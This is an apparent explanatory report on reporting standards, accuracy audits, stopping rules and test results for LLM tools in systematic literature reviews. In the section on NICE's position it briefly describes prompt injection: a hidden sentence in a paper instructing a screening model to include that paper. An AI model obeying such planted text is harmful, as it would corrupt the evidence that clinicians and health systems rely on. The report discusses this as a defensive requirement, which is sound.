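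Moher and colleagues do not criticise any individual item, and they agree that PRISMA 2020 needs guidance on AI tools. Holst and colleagues had acknowledged that their checklist lacked a formal consensus process. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the name, and the Executive has the better case there, because an editor who sees "PRISMA" on a checklist will reasonably assume that it has official backing. The complaint about slow procedures is also fair. Another extension, PRISMA-AI, was still unpublished in December 2025, three years after its announcement, and it mainly concerns reviews *about* medical AI. Until an official alternative exists, a review team loses little by completing the Hamburg checklist, provided it describes the checklist as unofficial.

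Moher and colleagues promised that consensus-based guidance on AI would "soon" be available on the PRISMA website, but there was no clear sign of it by late November 2026. It was not among the 42 journal articles in a 21 November list of works citing *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*. This is weak evidence that the guidance had not been published, because official guidance would not necessarily cite a checklist that the Executive had rejected.

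### Rules for evidence on new treatments

Health technology assessment bodies advise health systems on which treatments to pay for, and drug companies send them systematic reviews as evidence. ISPOR, a professional society for researchers in this field, has produced a reporting framework for LLMs and assessed which tasks they can perform.

The reporting framework is Fleurence, Dawoud and colleagues' *ELEVATE-GenAI*, which covers both evidence synthesis and economic modelling. It has ten domains, including model characteristics, accuracy, reproducibility, and fairness and bias, and a checklist for authors. Fleurence and colleagues tried it on only two published studies, one of evidence synthesis and one of economic modelling, and acknowledge it needs further testing.

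In *Generative AI for Systematic Literature Reviews*, an ISPOR task force then used 115 studies to assess what the tools can do in seven tasks, from writing the search strategy to writing the report. The evidence was strongest for screening titles and abstracts and for extracting structured data, in both cases with a person involved and priority given to recall. Risk-of-bias assessment was among the tasks for which AI was least ready. The task force did not support letting AI perform any of the seven tasks autonomously.

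The 115 studies date from November 2022 to July 2025, so all are more than a year old, and many of them tested models that vendors have since replaced. The conclusion about autonomous use is a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but it does not establish that current models would fail the same tests.

NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, has even older rules, which it last reviewed in August 2024. In *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* (NICE, 2024), it says companies should use AI only where it has demonstrable value, and to augment human involvement rather than replace it. They should discuss their plans with NICE, declare and justify their use of AI, and present the results of validation. They remain accountable for everything they submit.

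NICE also expects evidence of protection against prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. For example, someone could hide a sentence in a paper telling the model to include that paper in the review. A human reviewer would never see the sentence, or would ignore it, so the older standards had no reason to cover prompt injection.

NICE's *How this position statement was developed* treats data extraction by LLMs as less well established than searching and screening. NICE stresses that its list of possible uses is not an endorsement, and it has promised to revisit its position if significant new evidence appears.

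### Does any of the rules set a minimum recall?

The table compares what each set of rules requires on accuracy.

| Rules | Who they are for | What they require on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position statement | Authors publishing with the four organisations | Evidence that the tool will not undermine the review |
| RAISE | Reviewers, methodologists, organisations and developers | Validation for the intended use, and a decision on whether performance is acceptable |
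| PRISMA-trAIce | Any review team that chooses to use it | A report of any performance tests, where feasible |
| ELEVATE-GenAI | Researchers in health economics and outcomes | A report on accuracy, as one of ten domains |
| ISPOR task force | The same field | Recommended measures for each task |
| NICE | Organisations submitting evidence | Technical and external validation, with results |

None of these entries includes a minimum recall or a maximum error rate. Martin, Simon and Fox also found no numerical thresholds at health technology assessment bodies (*Setting the Bar Without a Number*, a conference abstract from November 2026). They work for a consultancy and used an LLM to search for the guidance. They describe a consensus among NICE and its Canadian and German counterparts that AI must have very high sensitivity and be "non-inferior" to two human reviewers. NICE's published position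 contains no such test, so their summary may be stricter than the actual rule.

A non-inferiority test needs a numerical margin, because it shows that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than that amount. Suppose two people find 98% of the eligible studies and a tool finds 96%. Sampling error aside, the tool passes if the margin is three percentage points and fails if it is one. Without a stated margin, a company could call almost any tool non-inferior.

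Review organisations know that the field has no agreed level of acceptable performance for AI. Thomas and Hair acknowledge this, and Cochrane lists accuracy benchmarks among the topics that its joint AI methods group is exploring. CESAR, a Cochrane study of AI tools in real reviews, does have its own numerical limits. Flemyng's survey of expectations was a first step. Respondents typically expected AI-assisted screening to have a recall of roughly 85% to 93%, but some were unsure what recall and precision meant in the questions, so these figures are a poor basis for a rule.

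#### The case for a fixed number

A team that sets its own standard can set it after seeing the results. If a pilot gives a recall of 88%, the team can argue that 88% is enough for its topic, and an editor has no agreed figure to compare it with. The protocol template does not prevent this, because a team can run the pilot before registering the protocol.

The problem is worse when the team has money at stake. A company reviewing its own drug could benefit if the screener missed an unfavourable trial, and a vague standard makes it easier to defend choosing a tool carelessly. A published minimum would also give developers a common target and help editors who know little about machine learning.

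#### The case for validation in context

Whether an AI tool's recall is safe can depend on its role in the review. Flemyng and colleagues note that rapid reviews often have one person screen the abstracts, which carries an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. They suggest adding AI as a second reviewer.

If the tool has 90% recall and screens alone, it would miss 10 in every 100 eligible studies. Suppose it instead screens alongside a person who misses 13 in 100, and the team keeps every record that either selects. Together they would miss only about one in 100 if their errors were unrelated. If the person missed everything the tool missed, they would miss 10, which is still fewer than the person would miss alone. A universal minimum recall of 95% would rule out the tool in both roles, although adding it to a human screener can only improve recall.

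The effect of missing a study also depends on which study is missed. In the two-trial zinc example, missing either trial gives a recall of 50%. Missing the trial that found no effect changes the estimate by less than half a day, but missing the other reduces it to zero. Either omission might be acceptable in a review that maps the research on a topic, but not in one that a guideline panel uses to decide whether to recommend zinc.

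These arguments count against a single minimum recall for every review, but they do not justify letting each team choose its own minimum at any time. Organisations could set a default minimum for each role, such as sole screener or second screener, and require teams to justify any departure in the protocol before they test the tool, much as Cochrane does with MECIR's mandatory standards. The default would also need to specify how to measure recall, since a tool could otherwise meet it by scoring well on an easy test set.

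### Do review teams follow the rules?

Most of the evidence on compliance predates the rules, so it mainly shows how much practice would have to change. Scotti and colleagues drew the largest sample, which ends in 2024, from the journals of three of the four organisations behind the joint statement. A minority of the syntheses reported automation, and many of those omitted the stopping rule, any validation of the model, or the reason for choosing the tool. The joint statement now requires authors to justify and validate their tools, so many reviews in the organisations' own journals would not have complied.

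*Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* covers a wider range of journals. Of its 188 reviews with an AI statement, all found in May 2025, only two reported their prompts and another two described in general terms what the LLM did. The missing detail is less serious than these numbers suggest, because all but 15 of the teams had used the tools only for writing, a use the joint statement would often not require them to disclose. Only one of those 15 teams gave a prompt or a description, and that team had used ChatGPT for writing and for statistical code.

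A more basic obstacle is that 109 of the 188 reviews in the same sample (58%) did not report a registered protocol. Under the joint statement, authors should plan their use of AI in the protocol. Without one, an auditor cannot tell whether a team chose its tool and its standard of accuracy before seeing the results. The sample may not be typical, since about 70% of the reviews came from journals that Elsevier publishes or supports. It also excludes teams that used AI without a disclosure statement, whose reporting was presumably no better.

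*Reporting software tools and automation in the protocols of evidence syntheses* (Jemioło, Storman and colleagues, 2026) examines how review teams describe software and automation in their protocols. The completed study was published online in April 2026. Jemioło also co-wrote the joint statement.

Jay, Morgan and colleagues are comparing the methodological quality of AI-assisted and traditional reviews. They published their protocol, *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, in May 2026 and plan to release results in mid-2027. They will match each AI-assisted review from 2023 to 2025 with two traditional ones of the same type, on a similar clinical topic and from about the same time. Two people will independently rate the reviews with AMSTAR 2 and the PRISMA checklist, and with ROBIS where it applies.

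Jay and colleagues will also score how well the AI-assisted reviews disclose six things: the tool, its version or date, the stages at which the team used it, the prompts or settings, human oversight, and data governance. The scores should provide a useful baseline, but they will show little about the joint statement's effect because nearly all of these reviews were written before it appeared.

Another weakness of the quality comparison is that Jay and colleagues will classify a review as AI-assisted only if its authors report using AI. Some of the "traditional" reviews will probably come from teams that used AI without disclosing it, which could make the two groups look more alike than they are. Teams that disclose AI use may also be more careful in general, so their reviews could score well for reasons unrelated to AI.

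## How can an auditor measure what an automated screener misses?

A minimum recall would be of little use to an editor who could not check whether a tool had reached it. The check is simple when people have already labelled every record. In a live review, however, the eligible studies a tool rejected are unread and mixed in with thousands of irrelevant ones, so an auditor has to estimate their number from a sample.

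### The four counts

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 100 are eligible, and an AI screener has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 90%. A confusion matrix sorts the screener's decisions into four counts.

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 95 (true positives, TP) | 990 (false positives, FP) | 1,085 |
| Tool excludes | 5 (false negatives, FN) | 8,910 (true negatives, TN) | 8,915 |
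| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 95 ÷ 100 = 95% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 8,910 ÷ 9,900 = 90% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 95 ÷ 1,085 = 8.8% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all records | 9,005 ÷ 10,000 = 90.05% |
| Work saved | (TN + FN) ÷ all records | 8,915 ÷ 10,000 = 89.15% |

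The formula for work saved counts the five lost studies as a saving, since nobody has to read them. A stricter version subtracts the share of eligible studies lost, because discarding 5% of the records at random would save 5% of the work. By that version, the tool saves 84.15% of the work.

Accuracy is the most misleading of the five. A program that excluded every record would classify 9,900 of them correctly and score 99%, compared with the tool's 90%, without finding a single eligible study. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2026) report a similar result from a real test in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, which reanalyses the comparison of 18 LLMs by Delgado-Chaves and colleagues. In a review of about 4,500 records, Gemma 7B, a small model from 2024, found none of the 172 relevant papers and had an accuracy of 96.2%. Llama 3.1 8B, from the same year, found 82 of them but had a lower accuracy of 91.8%.

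### What a clean sample of excluded records proves

An auditor who does not know that the tool missed five studies might read a random sample of 500 of the 8,915 excluded records and find none eligible. If a proportion p of the excluded records were eligible, the chance of finding none in the sample would be about (1 − p)^500. That chance falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/500, or 0.6%, so 0.6% is the 95% upper limit on p. The tool could therefore have missed up to about 53 studies, and its recall could be as low as 95 ÷ (95 + 53), or about 64%.

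The 3/n shortcut ignores the pile's finite size, which an exact calculation takes into account. Each missed study has a 500 in 8,915 chance, or 5.6%, of being in the sample. If the tool had missed 52 studies, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be just under 5%, so the auditor can rule out 52 misses but not 51. The lowest plausible recall is then 65%, barely higher than the shortcut's answer.

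To support a claim of 95% recall, the auditor has to rule out a sixth missed study, because finding 95 studies out of 101 is only 94% recall. That takes a sample of about 3,500 records with no missed studies in it. If there were six missed studies, each would have a 39% chance of being in the sample, and the chance that none of them were would be 0.61 to the sixth power, about 5%.

| Clean sample, out of 8,915 | Most misses still possible | Lowest plausible recall |
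|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 11 | 90% |
| 3,503 | 5 | 95% |

Reading 3,503 titles and abstracts at 30 seconds each takes about 29 hours. People would then have read 4,588 of the original 10,000 records, including the 1,085 flagged ones, so the work saved falls from 89% to 54%.

Even then, the audit will probably find a missed study. If the tool missed five, a sample of this size has only about an 8% chance of containing none of them. When the auditor finds a missed study, the team adds it to the review, and the auditor then tests the recall of the corrected review. After finding one, the auditor would have to read about 4,640 records in total, and find no other missed studies, to support a claim of 95% recall.

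The fewer eligible studies a review has, the more excluded records an auditor must check to show that recall is at least 95%. If the tool had flagged 950 eligible studies instead of 95, a clean sample of about 510 from the same pile would be enough, because the review could miss 50 studies and still have 95% recall. In the zinc review, the screener found 19 eligible studies and excluded 4,900 records. Missing two eligible studies would bring recall below 95%, and to rule that out the auditor would need a clean sample of 3,804 records, or 78% of the pile. For a small review, a statistical guarantee of 95% recall takes nearly as much work as screening everything by hand.

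These calculations assume that the auditor draws the sample at random from all the excluded records, recognises every eligible study in it, and has confirmed that every flagged study counted as eligible is eligible. The limits are one-sided and cover only studies that the screener missed, not studies that the database search failed to retrieve.

An auditor should also be wary of a report that gives only the percentage of excluded records that were truly ineligible. With 53 misses among 8,915 records, that figure would be 99.4%, even though the tool had missed more than a third of the evidence.

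*LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a 2026 review of research on software testing, included an audit of this kind. Claude Opus 4.8 classified 2,245 records as "include", "maybe" or "exclude". People then screened every record the model had kept and a stratified sample of those it had excluded. Stratified sampling divides the excluded records into groups and samples each one separately, so an auditor can read more records from the groups where misses seem likely. The estimate of missed records then has to weight each group's result by the group's size. The review team also published the model's instructions, along with its decision and reason for every record, so an outsider can draw a new sample.

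A second LLM could read all 8,915 excluded records much faster than people could, but it may repeat the first one's mistakes. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek and Mistral models screened records separately, and people resolved the disagreements between the models. Such disagreements are a sensible place to look for missed studies, but checking them cannot replace having people read a random sample.

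Testing the tool on studies already known to be eligible takes far less reading. A tool with 95% recall would keep all of 59 randomly chosen eligible studies slightly less than 5% of the time, so keeping all 59 is good evidence that a tool's recall is above 95%. But known studies are rarely a random sample. Reviewers tend to know the famous trials with clear titles, which the tool is probably least likely to miss.

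### When can a team stop reading a ranked list?

Teams that use active learning face the same problem if they stop reading early, because the unread records are in effect excluded.

One simple rule is to estimate the number of eligible studies from a random sample at the start and stop after finding that many. *When to stop reviewing*, which tested stopping rules in ASReview, gives the example of a team that finds five relevant studies in a sample of 100 and so expects 500 among 10,000 records. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate is roughly 160 to 1,130.

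A larger sample does not solve the problem. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, considered a search that returns 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant. If the team samples 1,000 of the 20,000 and plans to stop once it has found 95% of the estimated number of relevant documents, recall would be below 95% in 48% of cases. In another 29%, the estimate would be so high that the team would read the whole list.

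Another popular rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row, such as 100. A long run suggests that relevant records have become rare, but recall depends on how many remain, which also depends on the length of the unread list. If 2% of the unread records are relevant, a team that stops with 500 unread would miss 10 relevant records, while a team that stops with 5,000 unread would miss 100.

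Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a statistical test instead. With a target recall of 95% and a confidence level of 95%, it works as follows:

1. The team reads down the ranked list until relevant records become scarce. It has now found F relevant records and has N left unread.
2. It stops following the ranking and draws records at random from those N. After n draws, it has found k more relevant records.
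3. It calculates K, the smallest number of relevant records among the N that would mean the review is still below its target. The formula is K = (F + k) ÷ 0.95 − F + 1, rounded down.
4. It calculates the probability of finding k or fewer relevant records in n draws if K of the N were relevant. This is a hypergeometric probability, the kind that applies to drawing cards from a pack without putting them back.
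5. If the probability is below 5%, the team stops. Otherwise it draws more records and repeats the calculation.

The audit of the 8,915 excluded records uses the same test. With F = 95 and k = 0, the formula gives K = 6, and the probability falls below 5% at 3,503 draws. Because the draws are random, the test does not depend on how good the ranking was, but a poor ranking leaves more relevant records unread, so the team has to read longer before it can stop.

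Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested the random-sampling rule on a million simulated samples in each of six scenarios. It stopped too early in about 5% of the samples, as intended. They also proposed a version that treats the most recently read part of the ranked list as a random sample. This version should be conservative, since the ranking normally makes relevant records more common in the part already read than in the unread part. On real data sets, their criteria saved an average of 17% of the work.

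Nobody seems to have found a better rule that is equally safe. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* (Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 stopping methods in simulations of ranked screening on 81 data sets. Only the 2020 method reliably reached its recall target, and it tended to stop late. The next best was usually safe, but it stopped too early in some simulations and never stopped in about half. Many rankings had plateaus, stretches with no relevant records before a new cluster appeared, and most methods stopped at them. In the median simulation, a team that knew when to stop would have found 99% of the relevant records after reading 49% of the list.

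Müller-Hansen is an author of both papers, although Repke and colleagues published their code so that others can repeat the comparison. More seriously, they excluded small data sets and most of those in which fewer than 1% of records were relevant. The average data set had 167 relevant records, so the results may not carry over to a search like the zinc one, with 20 eligible records among 5,000.

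Review teams have started using automated screening without waiting for a safe stopping rule. In *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, Callaghan and colleagues (2024) noted that review guidelines did not yet sanction the use of machine learning to reduce screening work, because of the risk of missing studies. Yet 96 of the teams sampled by Scotti and colleagues had already let software exclude records. Of these, 57 did not state a stopping rule, and only seven discussed possible biases or limitations. This is partly because of limitations in the software. According to Repke and colleagues, NACSOS is the only major screening platform with a built-in statistical stopping rule, and some popular platforms do not give users the figures they would need to apply one elsewhere. PIK, a climate research institute in Potsdam,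 publishes Buscar, a program that does the calculation, but has validated it only at the setting that matches the 2020 method.

LLMs can also rank records if the team asks for a score instead of a yes or no. *Operationalising LLM-assisted screening of literature to support systematic reviews* (2026) identifies three practical choices that affect reliability: which models to use, how to merge their scores into one ranking, and where to set the cut-off. *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery* (2026) sorted 3,233 papers by the average score from two models and kept the 569 above 0.90, the point where the scores began to fall steeply. Recall against human consensus was 0.909, so the cut-off missed about one relevant paper in eleven.

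That may be acceptable in a rapid review. But the curve reflects only how confident the models were, and a relevant paper that both models confidently rejected would be far below the cut-off. The 2020 test works with any ranking, including an LLM's, so the team could have sampled the remaining 2,664 papers at random to estimate how many were relevant.

### Lost evidence and the price of a miss

Researchers who compare AI screeners often publish too little to show what the tools missed. Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 papers on LLM screening. Seven gave complete confusion matrices, and 17 reported accuracy. Five claimed that the tools saved work, but none of these accounted for the consequences of missing studies.

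Their first recommendation is to report "lost evidence", defined as one minus recall. This adds no new information, but "this tool lost 44% of the relevant studies" is harder to overlook than "recall was 0.56". They also want researchers to publish all four counts for every combination of model, prompt and review, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

For comparing tools, they recommend the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for decisions no better than chance:

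MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) treats missing a relevant study and including an irrelevant one as equally bad. The weighted version multiplies the numbers of true positives and false negatives by a weight, w, before applying the same formula. Madeyski and colleagues suggest a default weight of 10 and illustrate its effect with a software engineering review of 9,695 papers, 515 of them relevant.

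| Model | Relevant papers found | Irrelevant papers flagged | Accuracy | Lost evidence | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 213 | 94.4% | 63.3% | 0.387 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 331 | 94.3% | 43.9% | 0.481 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4o | 485 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 5.8% | 0.401 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 505 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 1.9% | 0.093 | 0.228 |

The model with the highest accuracy missed nearly two-thirds of the evidence, and the one with the highest plain MCC missed 44%. GPT-4o scores highest on weighted MCC. GPT-4.1 nano, which missed the least evidence but wrongly flagged most of the irrelevant papers as relevant, gets a low weighted MCC.

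The default weight can still lead an auditor to pick a poor screener. In the 10,000-record example, a stricter tool with 60% recall and 99% specificity would miss 40 studies instead of the original tool's 5, but it would wrongly flag only 99 records instead of 990. At a weight of 10, the stricter tool's weighted MCC is 0.70, against 0.64 for the original. The original tool scores higher only once the weight reaches 16.

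A weight of 10 implies that missing a relevant study is as bad as reading ten irrelevant abstracts, which takes about five minutes. Few people who rely on systematic reviews would accept that trade-off. Madeyski and colleagues call the default of 10 conservative because, in their largest reanalysis, every change in the top-ranked model happened at a weight below 7. They acknowledge having no independent reason for choosing 10 and cite another team that used 30.

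They also offer a safeguard that matters more than the exact weight. Before using an LLM in its own review, a team should decide how much lost evidence it can accept, then test the tool on a random sample of its records. It should use weighted MCC only to choose among the options that meet that limit. If none do, the team should change the prompt or model, or have people do the screening.

Another recommendation, from Madeyski and colleagues, is to count a record as flagged and send it to a person when the model gives no usable answer, perhaps because the connection failed or the reply was in the wrong format. Delgado-Chaves and colleagues instead left such records out of their calculations. Suppose a tool flags 90 of 100 eligible studies, rejects five and gives no answer for the other five. Leaving out the unanswered records gives a recall of 90 ÷ 95, or 94.7%, but if the software treats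 no answer as a rejection, the review finds only 90% of the eligible studies. Counting the unanswered records as flagged gives a recall of 95%, though someone has to read the extra records.

The four counts should also describe the workflow a team will actually use. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), a preregistered study, compared whole workflows, including how human and model decisions were combined. One review lead, a team of four assistants and seven LLM runs screened the same 1,131 records, and the researchers measured recall against 316 studies they had verified as eligible. Only 859 of the records had a full-text assessment. An eligible study among the other 272 would not have counted as a miss for anyone, so the true recall of every workflow could be somewhat lower than reported.

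### Tests on reviews the model may already know

Most evaluators test AI screeners on published reviews, because people have already labelled the records. An LLM may have been trained on those reviews. A published review names the studies it included, often with a table describing each one, and later papers may repeat the list. A model shown an abstract from the zinc review might therefore keep a trial because it has learned to associate that trial with zinc reviews, without applying the eligibility criteria. Its recall would be high in the test but lower on a new question. Researchers call this data leakage or contamination.

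Few evaluators have guarded against this problem. Of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined, nine tested LLMs prospectively, which avoids it. Among the others, only one team reported using data published after the release of the model it tested.

It is hard to tell how much leakage inflates the scores. Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Chelli and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard to reproduce the reference lists of 11 published reviews. The chatbots reproduced at most 13.7% of the references. This is only weak evidence that leakage is small, because the models are now old and recognising a study from its abstract is easier than naming it from memory.

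Madeyski and colleagues checked whether leakage could explain why MCC and weighted MCC favoured different models in their software engineering data. They found similar disagreements in the medical reviews that Delgado-Chaves and colleagues had used, and concluded that the measures themselves caused the disagreements. This is a fair argument about how the models rank against each other, but it does not rule out that leakage raised all of their scores.

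The safest test is a review still in progress, because its final list of included studies does not exist yet. The next best is a review published after the model's training data ends, provided the tool cannot find the answers on the web during the test. An auditor who has only older reviews could change one criterion so that the published list becomes wrong. If the zinc review covered adults, for example, the auditor could ask for trials in children and have people label the records again. A model that kept selecting the adult trials would be either relying on memory or misreading the new criterion. Either way, its score on the original review would be a poor guide to its recall on a new one.

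## What have studies of automated searching and screening found?

Most tests of automated searching have found low recall, although some recent results are better. Automated screening has generally performed better, but a model that finds nearly every eligible study in one review may miss a large share in the next, and a review team cannot easily predict which will happen.

### Database queries written by LLMs

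*Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025) compared queries written by ten LLMs with queries written by people for the same 72 review topics. The models, all released by early 2025, ranged from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1. The researchers ran each query in PubMed, the main free database of medical papers, and counted how many relevant records it retrieved, using relevance judgments that reviewers had made from the abstracts.

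The human queries averaged 84% recall and 2% precision. The highest LLM recall was 65%, from o1, with 11% precision. If a topic had 100 relevant records, a human query with those averages would find 84 of them among about 4,000 results, and o1's would find 65 among about 600. Using o1's query would save about 28 hours of reading at 30 seconds per abstract, but it would miss 19 more relevant records before screening began.

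Recall depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4's ranged from 12% to 32% across five prompts. With a prompt that included a good example query, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached 58%, slightly higher than o1 with the same prompt.

Two earlier experiments on the same topics had produced very different results. In 2023, some of Wang's team got a recall of about 50% from ChatGPT with the best prompt. Staudinger and colleagues tried to reproduce this in 2024 and never got above 15%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap to malformed queries, such as those with an unclosed bracket, which retrieve nothing. Staudinger and colleagues counted these as failed searches, while the 2023 team discarded them and asked ChatGPT again. A person would notice a search with no results, so the lower figure probably underestimates recall under supervision. A fully automated system needs to check for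 empty results, but this check will not catch a valid query that lacks an important synonym.

More recent results are closer to what people achieve. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) describes a method in which an LLM, in separate steps, extracts the PICO elements from the review's objective, lists the concepts, expands each into alternative terms and assembles the query. It reports an average recall of 0.9 on part of a test collection. In *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study*, Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro on five of their own reviews between October 2025 and February 2026, using simple prompts and the ordinary ChatGPT interface. Its queries captured 85% of the studies in the final reviews. These tests used different topics from Wang's earlier ones, and five reviews is a small sample,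 but together the results suggest that LLM queries have improved considerably since o1.

Even a good query needs an expert to check it, partly because an LLM can invent subject headings, the standard labels that indexers attach to records. Each database has its own set. If the query joins an invented heading to other terms with OR, the database still returns plenty of records, and the searcher may not notice the error. In *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools*, Wills (2026), a search specialist, writes that someone would have to confirm every heading in every database and look for missing ones. Wills estimates, without having measured it, that this would take about as long as translating the query by hand, which suggests that checking a translated query is not always quick.

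### Why a short, relevant list can still fail

AI search assistants have lower recall but much higher precision than database queries. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* used Elicit to repeat the searches for four completed reviews.

| Search | Average recall | Range | Average precision | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicit | 37.9% | 25.5% to 69.2% | 39.6% | 26.7% to 46.2% |
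| Original reviews | 93.5% | 87.2% to 98.0% | 7.55% | 0.65% to 14.7% |

If a review has 20 eligible trials, a search with Elicit's average performance would return about 19 papers, seven or eight of them eligible. The original kind of search would return about 250 records, including 19 of the 20 trials. Someone who wants a quick introduction to the topic would reasonably prefer the shorter list. It is not enough on its own for a systematic review, because 12 or 13 trials are missing and could change the pooled result substantially if their findings differ.

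Anyone reading the list can judge its precision but not its recall. A list full of relevant papers looks like the product of a thorough search, even if it omits many others. A user who knows the field might notice the absence of a famous trial, but not of an obscure one.

A tool's coverage, meaning the papers it can search, limits its recall. Running two assistants that draw on the same database is not equivalent to searching two bibliographic databases. Both will miss a trial that appears only in a register or another source outside that database, and their agreement may give the team false confidence. A team that uses several assistants should therefore find out what each one searches.

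Elicit found some eligible studies that the original database searches had missed. This supports using it to supplement a conventional search, where its low recall does no harm and its high precision means little extra reading.

Adam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, summarised a wider set of results from a review for a US government health research agency. Across 18 studies published by October 2025, which covered 22 search tools, median recall was 17% and median precision was 7%. But recall ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular tool. The results also combine assistants with query writers and older models with newer ones, and some of the worst scores may come from malformed queries.

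### Screening 23 Cochrane reviews

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests of LLM screening. The researchers took all 23 reviews from one 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library, repeated the searches and obtained 119,695 records with abstracts. They counted a record as eligible if the Cochrane team had included it in the finished review. They tested six models, all from 2024 or earlier: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

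The team first tried several prompts on 800 records. Some prompts only asked for a decision, and others told the model to favour inclusion, in strengths from "mild" to "extreme". The more a prompt favoured inclusion, the more eligible studies the models kept and the lower their precision. With the "heavy" prompt, GPT-3.5 kept every eligible record. Three human researchers who screened the same 800 records found at most 77.5% of the eligible ones.

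That comparison makes the models look better than they would against a real review team, which knows its subject and can discuss the criteria. The three people were working from published criteria on 23 unfamiliar topics. A more useful benchmark is an earlier randomised trial, cited by Sanghera and colleagues, in which single screeners found 87% of relevant studies and pairs found 97%.

The researchers then ran five models, each with one chosen prompt, on all 119,695 records. Recall ranged from 75.6% to 100%, depending on the model and prompt. Precision had reached 92.7% in the small test but was between 0.4% and 9.6% on the full set.

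Precision could have fallen that far without the models getting any worse, because eligible records were much rarer in the full set. Of the 800 records in the small test, 529 were ineligible (23 from each review) and 271, about a third, were eligible. Those 271 made up only 0.2% of the full set. A screener with 95% recall and 95% specificity would keep about 257 eligible records in either test. It would also keep 26 ineligible records in the small test, for a precision of 91%, and nearly 6,000 in the full one, for a precision of 4%. An auditor should therefore ignore the precision reported for any test set with an artificially high share of eligible studies.

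### Combining screeners

An ensemble combines the decisions of two or more screeners. Under an inclusive rule, the team keeps any record that either screener selects, and under a strict rule, only those that both select. The results below are for a search that returns 10,000 records, 100 of them eligible, and two tools that each have 90% recall and 95% specificity, assuming their errors are unrelated.

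| Rule | Eligible records kept | Ineligible records kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool alone | 90 | 495 | 90% | 15% |
| Either tool selects it | 99 | 965 | 99% | 9% |
| Both tools select it | 81 | 25 | 81% | 76% |

The inclusive rule raises recall because a study is lost only when both tools reject it, but it lowers precision because it keeps every record that either tool wrongly selects. Here the team has to read 479 more abstracts, about four hours' work, to recover nine studies, which most reviewers would consider worthwhile. If the tools share half of their misses, however, the rule recovers only five.

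Sanghera and colleagues found 66 inclusive ensembles with perfect recall on the 800 records. Sixty paired two LLM setups, and six paired an LLM with a person. The best precision among these was 45.8%. On the full set, the best ensemble precision was 14.5%, and ensembles reduced the screening workload by 38% to 99%.

The 66 perfect scores are weaker evidence for ensembles than they look. All of the LLM pairs with the best precision included GPT-3.5 with the "heavy" prompt, which found every eligible record by itself. Pairing it with any program, even one that rejected every record, would have produced a perfect score under the inclusive rule. GPT-3.5 was also not very selective, since with 100% recall and 45.8% precision it must have kept nearly 600 of the 800 records. To show that combining models helps, researchers need to report how many studies a pair finds when each model misses some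 by itself.

The strict rule, under which both models had to agree, can also work if both are permissive. GPT-3.5 with the "heavy" prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the "extreme" prompt had a combined recall of 99.6% on the small set.

### Better prompts and newer models

Cao, Sang and colleagues showed in 2025 that, with careful prompting, an old model could achieve about the same recall in abstract screening as a pair of human screeners. They developed prompt templates for a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and tested them on 48,425 records from ten reviews, keeping the records used to refine the prompts separate from those used to score them. Recall averaged 97.7% and specificity 85.2%. In a search with 100 eligible studies among 10,000 records, that would mean missing two or three studies and reading about 1,560 abstracts.

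Newer models have not always done better. In the test by Pietrancosta and colleagues, GPT-5 Pro had a recall of 80% and a specificity of 85% in abstract screening. At the full-text stage, its recall fell to 46%, so it would have lost more than half of the eligible studies even if every earlier step had been perfect. Its specificity at that stage was 99%, so it was probably applying the criteria too strictly, and a more permissive prompt might have recovered many of the lost studies. The researchers deliberately used simple prompts, as an ordinary review team might, and note that this tends to understate what a model can do in screening.

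Elicit advertises 97% recall and 93% specificity for its abstract screening, and 99.5% recall and 70% specificity for its full-text screening. These are the vendor's own figures, but the full-text balance is sensible because a person can quickly reject a wrongly included paper at that stage.

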